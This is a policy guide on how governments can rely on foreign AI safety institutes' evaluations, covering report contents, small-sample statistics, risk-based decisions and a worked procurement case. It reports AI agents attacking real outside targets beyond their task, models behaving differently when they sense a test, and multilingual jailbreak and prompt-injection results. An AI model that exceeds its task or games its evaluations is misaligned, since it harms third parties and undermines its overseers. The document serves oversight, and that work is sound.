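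Australia plans to go beyond reading foreign evaluations by having its AI Safety Institute carry out independent assessments of models for a new regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do this would come from. If staffing is a concern even for a country with an institute and a large cyber agency, a smaller country has good reason to keep relying on foreign tests and to run only those that nobody abroad will run for it, such as tests in its own language.

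Some states cannot afford even three posts. They could share an evaluation reader with their neighbours, much as Caribbean countries use joint assessments of medicines. The lawyer and the sector expert are harder to share, because most of what they know applies to one country.

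## Obtaining and reading the evaluation report

Once a ministry has listed an institute and hired someone who can read evaluations, it needs the report. WHO warns that lack of access to complete assessments can be a major barrier to reliance. Under its transparency principle, the reference authority should therefore publish its assessments, preferably in a common language, and the relying authority must disclose whom it relies on and why.

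A ministry can fulfil its own duty without help by stating how it used a foreign report. It might write, "We used the British institute's report as evidence of the model's cyber capability. We did not use it to judge the model's safeguards, which it does not cover." But the ministry cannot make a foreign institute publish its evaluation. WHO encourages regulators that want to serve as reference agencies to issue public reports, and an AI institute may not want that role.

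### Where to get the report

WHO says the relying authority should use the public report as its main source. If there is none, or if the authority needs confidential details, the manufacturer should provide the assessment report if it has a copy. Otherwise, the authority can ask its foreign counterpart for the non-public report. The counterpart may need the manufacturer's consent to share it, and may want a signed confidentiality agreement and a secure channel.

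The institute may give an AI developer a more detailed report than any it publishes, because the developer needs to know about weaknesses to fix them. The official should ask the developer for a copy of that report and not accept its system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) instead. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, found that recent cards from some of the largest developers explain little about why the developer chose the tests it reports or whether it ran others. A developer could also pass on only the favourable pages of the institute's report, so the official should ask the institute to confirm that the copy is complete.

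A ministry that is buying the model can require the report in its tender, while one that wants to issue a warning has to rely on the developer to share it voluntarily.

Obtaining the institute's confidential version usually depends on the developer too, because an institute that relies on the developer for voluntary access will hesitate to share a report against its wishes. The official can save time by writing to both at once, asking the institute for the report and the developer for its consent.

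### What the report should contain

Canada's institute is part of the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED). *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), the institute's post for other evaluators, lists the minimum that a report should disclose, so it is also a useful checklist for readers.

The report should start with the evaluation's purpose and the context of use it applies to. Evaluators simulating an ordinary user might ask a question once, while those simulating a criminal might ask it in hundreds of ways. The same model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

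The evaluators should describe their method clearly enough for a reader to judge whether the test measures what they claim. They should explain how they calculated the score and, if another language model did the grading, which model it was, what instructions it had, and how far people checked its work. They should also describe the test questions, including what language they are in and how old they are. ISED gives the example of asking who the Canadian prime minister is. The correct answer changes over time, so a model can give the right answer and be marked wrong because the answer key is out of date.

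The next items are the model's exact version and settings, followed by the uncertainty and limits of the results. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all reports. It also wants evaluators to disclose whether a test is saturated, meaning most models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

Finally, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. More than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out what this means for private evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, no AI company should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make the evaluator's payment depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. Some signatories may hope to do this work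 themselves, but the conditions would restrict them too. A government institute easily meets the ownership condition, but its editorial control is still worth asking about, because an institute that needs a developer's cooperation may let the developer comment on a draft.

Even a good report can omit information. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described how Anthropic's model performed on simulated attacks. The table compares this post with ISED's list.

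| Required content | What the UK post provides | What an official should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | To measure how well the model attacks networks when someone directs it to and gives it access | Nothing further |
| Method | A 32-step simulated attack, scored by steps and by complete attacks, with more detail in a separate paper | How many attempts the model had at a second simulated network, which it did not complete |
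| Model and settings | Claude Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Which version of the model this was |
| Uncertainty | The number of attempts, and the range of steps completed | A confidence interval for the share of complete attacks |
| Limits | No active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms | Results on defended networks, once the institute has them |
| Conflicts of interest | No statement | On what terms Anthropic gave access, and whether it could change the text |

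The missing version mattered in May, when the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported stronger results from a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. Anyone who had filed the April result under "Claude Mythos Preview" then had two different sets of results under one name.

### What an institute may withhold, and from whom

ISED recommends openness by default but accepts three reasons to withhold material. Some test questions contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. A full account of how evaluators bypassed a model's safeguards would teach others to do the same. Developers may also train later models on published test questions, intentionally or not, and those models may then score well only because they have seen the answers.

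How much to withhold depends on the reader, and ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive information under suitable controls. The developer may need the full details, including vulnerabilities.

A relying ministry should ask for the treatment that ISED suggests for trusted actors. Even though the ministry is part of a government, the institute will want to know who will read the report and how it will be stored. A ministry that cannot protect a list of working attacks shouldn't request one. It can usually do its job with a description of how the institute built and checked the test, which ISED wants evaluators to provide even when they withhold the test questions.

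The institutes may be less generous in practice. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the other members of the International Network. For any information that would be useful to share, they would ask whether it might be sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. She sorts the information accordingly:

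- The institutes should share "no brainers" by default. These include standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- They should decide case by case on a "gray area" that includes detailed test methods, preliminary research, forecasts, and evaluation results shared after a model's release.
- They should not share "high trust" information with the Network by default, though they might give it to a close ally. It includes results shared before release, early access to models, model weights, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

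No evaluation result is in the default group, even for fellow members of the Network, and a state outside the Network should expect less. But results from pre-release tests move from "high trust" to "gray area" once the model is on the market, so an institute that refuses a request before the launch may grant it afterward. Thurnherr also notes that the level of detail matters, so the official can ask for a shorter version.

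Thurnherr calls her proposal tentative. She wrote it before the American restrictions of 2026 and from the viewpoint of the two institutes, not the states that might use their reports. Her main concern, that companies will share less with an institute that shares too much with others, still applies wherever access is voluntary.

### Reading three successes in ten

The simulated attack in the UK post takes place on a company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

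Ten attempts are too few for an official to conclude that the model's success rate was 30 percent or that it then doubled. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run will, by chance, complete three or fewer of ten attempts about 17 percent of the time.

A confidence interval shows how much room to leave for luck. The Wilson method works well for small numbers of attempts:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

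Here $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeeded, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is about 36 percent plus or minus 25 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10, the interval runs from 31 to 83 percent. The intervals overlap between 31 and 60 percent, so both checkpoints could have the same true rate.

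Overlap is only a rough check, because two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37 percent of such comparisons. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 percent.

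The newer checkpoint is probably better, though part of the evidence comes from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower". The AI Security Institute reports that the checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and that no model had done so before. An official can reasonably write that the model improved between the two posts, but not that its success rate doubled.

The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older checkpoint and 6 of 10 for the newer one. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is best.

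The interval for The Last Ones also gives no range for other networks. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74 to 89 percent. Because those questions are a sample, the interval indicates how the model would do on similar questions. The ten attempts at The Last Ones all took place on one network, so their interval indicates only how the model would do if it attacked that network again. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says of evaluations in general that it is very difficult to ensure that results tell us much outside the settings tested.

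Despite this uncertainty, the result may be clear enough for some decisions. An attacker can try more than once, and at a true success rate of 30 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 97 percent. Even at 11 percent, the bottom of the interval, it is about 68 percent. Defenders of a real network might detect the early failures and shut the attacker out, which could not happen in the simulated one. But a state with old, poorly monitored systems has reason to start fixing them, and a more precise success rate would hardly change that.

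### Reading no successes in ten

A score of zero is easy to mistake for proof that the model cannot do something. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten attempts the answer is about 26 percent. A model that fails ten times out of ten could therefore still succeed about once in four attempts. (This is a one-sided 95 percent limit, which suits a result of zero because only the upper end is in doubt.)

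Ruling out a success rate of 1 percent takes 299 attempts without a success. When the number of attempts is large, the highest success rate still possible is approximately three divided by that number, so after 100 attempts without a success, the rate could still be about 3 percent.

These limits matter to the tax authority described earlier. Suppose an institute ran a coding assistant through ten sessions and it changed only the files it was asked to change. It could still make unwanted changes in a quarter of all sessions. Even after 299 clean sessions, the rate could be almost 1 percent, or about ten incidents a month if programmers run a thousand sessions a month.

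Institutes can run short tests hundreds of times, but not long ones. Each attempt at The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, so 299 attempts could use almost 30 billion. A relying state will nearly always have to work with wide uncertainty intervals for the longest and most realistic tests.

### Why a low score may mean little

Statistical analysis accounts for chance but not for a poor test set-up. If the evaluators gave the model too little time or unsuitable tools, repeating the test only measures more precisely how the model performs with those limits. If the model fails all 299 attempts, that rules out a 1 percent success rate only for the set-up tested, and an attacker may have a better one.

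For example, in one set of cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under this limit. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved the sixth task on every attempt. An official who saw only the capped result might have wrongly concluded that the sixth task was too hard for the model.

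Claude Mythos Preview's first result on Cooling Tower shows how quickly a low score can become outdated. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model version tested in April could not complete the attack. The AI Security Institute warned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck earlier, on the ordinary office systems. An energy regulator who missed that warning could have felt reassured until a newer checkpoint completed the attack about a month later. The April post also did not give the number of attempts, so the regulator could not have calculated an upper limit on the model's success rate.

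Drawing out a model's best performance takes time and access. In an older post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it was still far from being able to claim that it could find the most a determined person could achieve. The post describes three levels of testing. Light automated tests take a few days and give low confidence that the result is the model's best. Standard tests include manual work and take one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests can take several weeks. An institute that had a model for four days can have done only the light tests, even if its report is long.

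*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, argues that outside evaluators, including CAISI, currently lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any sign that a model has noticed it is under evaluation. The absence of such signs does not rule out detection, because a model may notice without writing it down. Detection can particularly affect safeguard and propensity tests, because a model that behaves well only under observation would get a good score.

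A high score is usually more informative than a low one. A model that took over a simulated network without cheating can do so at least under those conditions. The conditions can still inflate the score, as the lack of defenders did here. The token budget lowered it, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit. The reader should note both effects without assuming that they cancel out.

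### When the important findings are secret

A state could follow all this advice and still miss the findings that matter most. An institute that found a model able to help build a biological weapon would have good reason to keep the details private. The American government already classifies its benchmark for covered frontier models. A ministry that relies on public reports might therefore learn very little about the worst dangers, even if it learns a great deal about programming.

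This is less of a problem when the institute publishes its conclusion and withholds only the details. The British post disclosed that a model could take over a weakly defended network without explaining how. Relying states rarely need such details, and an institute can often safely provide what they do need: the conclusion, the test conditions and some idea of the uncertainty.

If the conclusion itself is secret, reading more carefully does not help, and the state may not even know that anyone ran a test. It should therefore never assume that no public report means nothing was found. Its best protection is to agree beforehand with the institute, or with the government behind it, on who will warn whom if a test reveals a serious danger. Such a promise might be easier to get than the reports, because a warning can be short.

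Suppose an ally sends a two-sentence warning that a certain model can help an untrained person with a dangerous laboratory procedure and that the tests are classified. The state can immediately take steps that are worthwhile even if the finding proves exaggerated, such as checking security at its laboratories and asking the developer which safeguards apply. It should be much slower to restrict the model's sale, because the supplier could not contest tests it hasn't been allowed to see.

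The official can still get more information than those two sentences contain by asking questions whose answers would not help an attacker. Did the evaluators test the version now on sale? Were its safeguards on? Did the result depend on more than ten attempts? Has anyone outside the testing team checked the result? An ally that cannot share any of the report may still be willing to answer these questions with a yes or no.

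Secret evidence also makes it harder for the relying state to fulfil its own duty of transparency. The state may be unable to publish the finding, but it can usually disclose that it used a confidential assessment, why it trusted the source, and which parts of the decision depended on the assessment. If the ally forbids even that, the state should consider whether it could defend the decision in court or parliament without mentioning the evidence.

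### Questions for the institute

Most gaps in a report have an innocent explanation, and a short letter may fill them. The questions below are inferred from the guidance for evaluators and the British results.

- Which version of the model did you test, when, and with which tools and safeguards?
- How many attempts does each result depend on, including the tests that the model failed?
- What limit did you set on each attempt, and was the model still improving when it reached the limit?
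- How long did you have the model, and what did you do to bring out its abilities?
- Did you choose the tests before you had access to the model, and did you run any that you have not reported?
- Did you see signs that the model had noticed the test?
- Could the developer change, delay or block the report?
- What have you withheld, and why?

The question about unreported tests matters because a reader cannot detect them from the report. Suppose two models are equally good and an institute compares them on twenty independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a false difference. The chance of at least one false difference is 64 percent, and a report that contained only that test would look convincing. Carro and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which evaluators record their plan beforehand and later explain any changes. They point out that drug developers often buried evidence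 that a medicine did not work or had side effects, and that most jurisdictions now require preregistration for clinical trials. The AI Security Institute has described drafting its reports and having them reviewed before it starts work on a model, so an official can reasonably ask to see the plan.

If no answer comes, the official has to decide how much the gap matters. She can ask whether the worst plausible answer would change the decision. If it would not, she can note the gap and carry on.

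If the model version is unknown, the ministry usually cannot rely on the report for a purchase, because it cannot establish that it is buying the product the institute tested. The version matters much less for network defence, since some version of the model could carry out the attack and attackers may obtain it. An unknown token budget hardly weakens a finding that the model succeeded, but it removes most of the value of a finding that the model failed. If the number of attempts is missing, the official should assume it was small.

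If the institute withholds material for a stated security reason, the official should trust the report only slightly less, provided that the institute explains its method and someone qualified outside the team has seen the withheld material. Failing to disclose the developer's influence over the text is more serious, but it does not affect every finding equally. A developer might well ask an institute to soften a criticism but would hardly ask it to add one, so the official should give less weight to the favourable findings and can largely rely on the unfavourable ones.

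## Deciding how far to rely, according to risk

After judging the quality of a foreign report, an official still has to decide how much further assessment to do. WHO leaves this to each authority's risk-based strategy. Using marketing authorisation as an example, it describes four levels of reliance, and the relying authority does more of the assessment at each level. The authority can verify that the product is the same one the foreign regulator assessed, confirm that the foreign findings apply at home, carry out an abridged assessment of the data, or assess the product jointly with other regulators.

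All four have a counterpart in AI. The working times below are estimates.

### Checking that the model is the same

WHO requires this check at every level. For medicines, it extends to the suppliers of the active ingredient. The manufacturer confirms the match in its application and points out anything it has learned since it applied to the foreign regulator.

The AI model on offer must be the same version as the one tested, with the same tools and safeguards. The supplier can list all three in a signed declaration, which an official compares with the foreign report. This takes about a day. If anything differs, the process stops until the supplier offers the tested product or the institute tests the one on offer.

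WHO is more lenient and allows justified differences once the manufacturer and the authority have assessed their effect. That is risky for AI because small changes can have unexpected effects. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists quantization (rounding the numbers in a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware) and the cloud host among the details that may change a test result. A ministry may therefore receive a quantized copy that has the right version number but is a different product from the one tested.

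### Finding out whether the results apply at home

A medicine can work differently in patients who have other illnesses or take other drugs. Where such differences matter, WHO expects the manufacturer to provide evidence. For AI, the differences are in languages, laws, uses and computer systems. The best evidence concerns language, because the International Network's members have compared languages in all three of their joint testing exercises.

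During the pilot in October and November 2024, the American institute tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The next exercise, which ended in February 2025, examined safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participating institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and judged the responses in their own languages. On average, one model responded acceptably 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of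 the English result.

Those averages hide some large gaps. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. Japan's institute ran its own test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. The attacks succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English against one model, and 33 and 23 percent against the other. A Japanese ministry with only the English results would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the first model was in Japanese.

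However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. A ministry therefore cannot allow for its own language by subtracting a few points from an English score.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also warns that safety training can work less well outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages. The brief cites the Network's exercise as an example, so it is only partly a separate source.

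A better score in the local language can be misleading too. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to do tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed models in nine languages. On tasks involving sensitive information, one model appeared 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspected that the model was simply worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since its tools also failed more often. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An official who finds that a model resists attacks in her language should check whether it can do ordinary work in that language before crediting its safeguards.

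Local law can change the meaning of a score. Canadian evaluators judged the Cantonese responses in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer worked as tests of malicious use. In the agent exercise, the pass or fail result on one task depends on whether the agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A health ministry should settle that question under its own privacy law before reading the score.

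A basic local check might take only two weeks. The ministry could write 200 prompts based on its own work and have two native speakers read each response. At three minutes per response, the reading would take 20 hours in total. The prompts should use local names and situations, because Vij and colleagues found literal translation insufficient. Even if all 200 responses were acceptable, the failure rate could still be about 1.5 percent.

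The ministry should not save those 20 hours by using another language model as the judge. In the 2025 language exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human readers on 18.9 percent of Japanese responses and 15 percent of Telugu ones. For agents, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 percent, depending on the judge and the language.

### Checking part of the institute's work

For an abridged assessment, a medicines regulator does its own review of the data, using the foreign report as a guide. The closest AI equivalent is to read a sample of the institute's transcripts and logs.

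The pilot exercise shows why this is useful. The British, American and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 percent in the British one and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean one. The three teams had used similar methods, and the Americans and Singaporeans had given the model the same worked examples. When they shared their code and logs, they found that their programs extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent after correction.

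Larger differences remained on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The American score was 82.7, the Singaporean 77.5 and the British 73.3. These differences came from deliberate choices, as the Americans had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. A ministry that compared an American score for one model with a British score for another could mistake a nine-point difference caused by method for a difference between the models. It should compare models only on scores from the same institute and set-up.

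The agent exercise suggests that some settings matter less. In its cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the European AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking tasks, normally with ten attempts at each. They then changed the prompts, the tools, the token limit and the randomness of the output, one at a time. Most changes made little difference, but the choice of benchmark made a large one. The evidence is limited because the teams tried only two models and two alternative prompts.

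Faults in the test environment may have affected the scores more. Seah and colleagues found signs of them, such as missing files or network errors, in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made both models look less capable than they were. An official with time to read only some of the transcripts should therefore start with the failed attempts.

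Reading a sample takes an experienced person about two weeks. The harder part is persuading the institute to share its logs.

The ministry could instead rerun a few tests. The French institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, recommends first asking which results would change the decision, then using light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it is still an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice. A light rerun can show that the supplier's copy performs much worse than the one the institute tested, but not that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

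### Assessing a model together

Medicines regulators can assess a product jointly by dividing the data between them, or by having one authority write a first review that they all discuss. The Network's exercises divided the work similarly, with each institute taking particular languages or parts of the analysis. But the exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and no government was waiting for the results to make a decision.

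These exercises also took a lot of work. For the agent exercise, the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools, and the report names about 70 contributors. The exercise that ended in February 2025 included a cybersecurity part with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. A relying state could hardly lead an exercise this large, and would have to allow several months just to take part.

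A smaller exercise between two countries is more realistic. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes one in which South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents could do customer service and office work without leaking data. A state without an institute could contribute native speakers and realistic local tasks. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten fraud tasks for the 2025 agent exercise, including phishing and impersonation.

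A state that wants a joint assessment will probably have to propose one. UK AISI's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting mentions plans for more guidance, especially on agents, but no fourth joint exercise.

### The models that a state can check least

WHO's suggestion to start with lower-risk products is poorly suited to a ministry with no testers, because the ministry needs the most help with the riskiest ones. Its staff can judge whether a model writes good letters to taxpayers, but they need a foreign institute to tell them whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Higher risk is a good reason to do more local assessment, yet the state can do hardly any for a risk like this, and the institute is least likely to share its logs from such tests.

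Starting with low-risk models still lets the ministry learn whether the institute answers questions, identifies versions correctly and admits mistakes. But a good record on office software is weak evidence about the institute's biology tests, which involve different specialists and methods.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the problem will grow because oversight depends on independent evaluation, which becomes harder as a system's abilities exceed the overseer's. Adding another institute may not help much if models behave differently under test, because a model that recognises one institute's test may also recognise another's. The paper compares six existing arrangements for governing AI, including the UK institute, using one person's ratings. Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions,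 so the argument is a hypothesis.

WHO's suggestion is about how to build trust and does not rule out reliance for dangerous products. WHO even wants regulators to give reliance more importance in a public health emergency. A state can therefore use a foreign report on the most dangerous models, but it needs to know how much the report should change its view.

### What an adverse or a clean report is worth

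The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before any test, there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The institute's test detects the capability in 70 percent of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of models that don't.

Among 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability. The test detects it in 140 of them and misses it in 60. Of the 800 harmless models, 40 get a false alarm and 760 get a clean report. After an adverse report, the probability that the model is dangerous is

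$$\frac{140}{140+40} \approx 78\%$$

After a clean report, it is

$$\frac{60}{60+760} \approx 7\%$$

The adverse report makes it likely that the model is dangerous. The clean report reduces the risk by almost two-thirds, but about one in fourteen models with clean reports is still dangerous.

A second clean report helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. If they are fully independent, the second test also clears 18 of the 60 dangerous models that the first one cleared, and 722 of the 760 harmless ones. The probability that a model with two clean reports is dangerous is then 18 in 740, or about 2 percent, down from 7 percent after one report. If the second test repeats all of the first one's errors, the probability stays at 7 percent. If it repeats the first result half the time and is independent otherwise, the probability is about 5 percent. An official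 with two clean reports should therefore find out whether the teams used different tasks, software and elicitation before treating the reports as two pieces of evidence.

The adverse report multiplies the odds of danger by 14 (70 divided by 5), while the clean report divides them by only about 3.2 (95 divided by 30). The adverse report changes the odds more because of the assumption that the test misses a danger more often than it gives a false alarm. If false alarms were more common than misses, and both error rates were below half, clean reports would deserve more weight than adverse ones.

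Some evidence suggests that misses are more common than false alarms. Japan's institute compared an automated judge with human readers on 400 Japanese responses from one model. The readers found 81 responses unacceptable. The judge flagged only 41 of these, and none that the readers accepted. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30 unacceptable responses, again without a false alarm. The readers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. The comparison also tested only the grading, not a whole evaluation. But the coding error in the pilot and the faulty hacking tasks also made models look less capable than they were.

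Adverse capability findings are also easier to verify, because another expert can check the record of a successful attack.

The case is weaker for propensity and safeguard tests. In the agent exercise, the two models passed about 46 and 23 percent of tasks on average, but a model could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to operate a tool. In English, models did not complete roughly 30 percent of the harmless tasks. An official who read every failure as dangerous behaviour would raise many false alarms. The automated judges also varied, and in Mandarin both were stricter than the human readers. Before acting on a poor score, the official should ask how many of the failures involved harm.

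The probabilities also depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

| Change to the invented example | Probability of danger after an adverse report | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78% | 7% |
| The test detects the capability only 40% of the time | 67% | 14% |
| The test gives a false alarm 20% of the time | 47% | 9% |
| Only 2% of such models have the capability | 22% | 0.6% |

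The last row applies to small or old models, which are unlikely to have the most dangerous capabilities. Most adverse reports about them would be false, even with the same test. A second adverse report from an independent test would raise the probability that the model has the capability from 22 to 80 percent, so a state should usually get one before doing anything expensive.

### What it costs to act on every alarm

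If a government acted on every adverse report in the original example, it would act against 180 models, 40 of them harmless. Hospitals and schools might lose useful products, which would defeat the WHO guidance's purpose of improving access to good products.

Whether to act depends on what the action costs and what it prevents. Let $C$ be the loss from acting against a harmless model and $L$ the loss avoided by acting against a dangerous one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of danger is greater than

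$$\frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to restrict what a coding assistant can do without approval. If the restriction would prevent nine times as much damage as it costs, the threshold is 10 percent. The ministry should restrict the assistant after an adverse report (78 percent) but not after a clean one (7 percent).

If a model can help with biological weapons, better laboratory security might prevent harm worth 99 times its cost. The security is then worthwhile if the probability that the model can help is above 1 percent, and that probability remains above 1 percent even after two independent clean reports. The government should not wait for the institute's findings before improving security, or relax security because the findings are reassuring.

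However, a ban on selling a model that anyone can download would stop few attackers. If the ban would prevent only a quarter as much loss as it causes, the threshold is 80 percent, and even the adverse report does not quite justify the ban.

An official will rarely know $C$ and $L$ this precisely, but rough guesses can show whether the report matters to the decision. They also show why a severe danger does not automatically justify a severe restriction. A state that refused every frontier model until the risk fell below 1 percent might never approve one. A state can usually protect people better with precautions that leave the model available.

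The table below applies this reasoning to four levels of harm, assuming that the model is the one that was tested. The scale is an inference from the example and WHO's four levels, and WHO has not published it.

| Consequence of a wrong finding | Adverse report | Clean report | Work the state adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lose time but can correct the mistakes, as with draft letters | Ask the supplier for an explanation, and choose another product if one is as good | Rely on it for the purchase | A short test in the local language |
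| A system loses records or leaks data, as with a coding assistant that acts alone | Rely on it to require human approval until the supplier shows that it has fixed the fault | Rely on it for a limited trial, with backups and restricted permissions | A local test, and a sample of the institute's transcripts |
| An essential service stops, as with software that controls a power grid | Rely on it to refuse or suspend use | Do not rely on it alone; also require a second report with different methods | An abridged assessment, and a trial of whether operators can take over |
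| Many people could die, as with help in making a biological weapon | Rely on it to strengthen precautions at once; seek an independent test before restricting sale | Do not rely on it to relax precautions | A joint assessment if a partner offers one; otherwise a written statement that the state could not check the finding |

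## A worked decision, from foreign report to review

This example uses real foreign evaluations, but the state and its own test results are invented. The state has five million people, no AI institute, and six technical staff in its central digital office. A supplier has offered its tax and health ministries an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent would read case files, draft letters to taxpayers and patients, and update records, mostly in a language with few speakers abroad.

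The chief information officer, who is accountable for the decision, first writes it down: "By 2 November 2026, I will decide whether the tax and health ministries may run this agent for correspondence and record-keeping. Until then, staff work without it." Waiting does little harm, so she can spend October collecting evidence.

Her rule, like the specimen rule for coding assistants, requires a propensity evaluation before an agent may act alone. UK AISI published such an evaluation of Astra on 28 September. The state had listed the institute only for cyber capability and safeguards, so she extends the listing to this one test and records her reasons. UK AISI had investigated similar behaviour in an incident of its own and had little to gain from criticising a developer whose cooperation it needs.

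### What UK AISI tested

The incident happened earlier in 2026, when UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

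For the new evaluation, the institute gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation. In these tasks, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by mistake. Other language models generated the response to everything GPT-6 Astra did, so it could not reach a real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that block help with attacks, were off.

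Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. The article does not give the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The confidence intervals would then be 18 to 43 percent for Astra and 2 to 17 percent for Sol, so even a test that small would suggest a real difference.

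OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, contains other figures from UK AISI. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more clearly. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12 and 29 percent. The institute may have used different tasks or counted different actions, so the official asks about this first in her letter. She does not need to wait for the reply, because she would take the same precautions at either rate.

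### What the ministries can conclude

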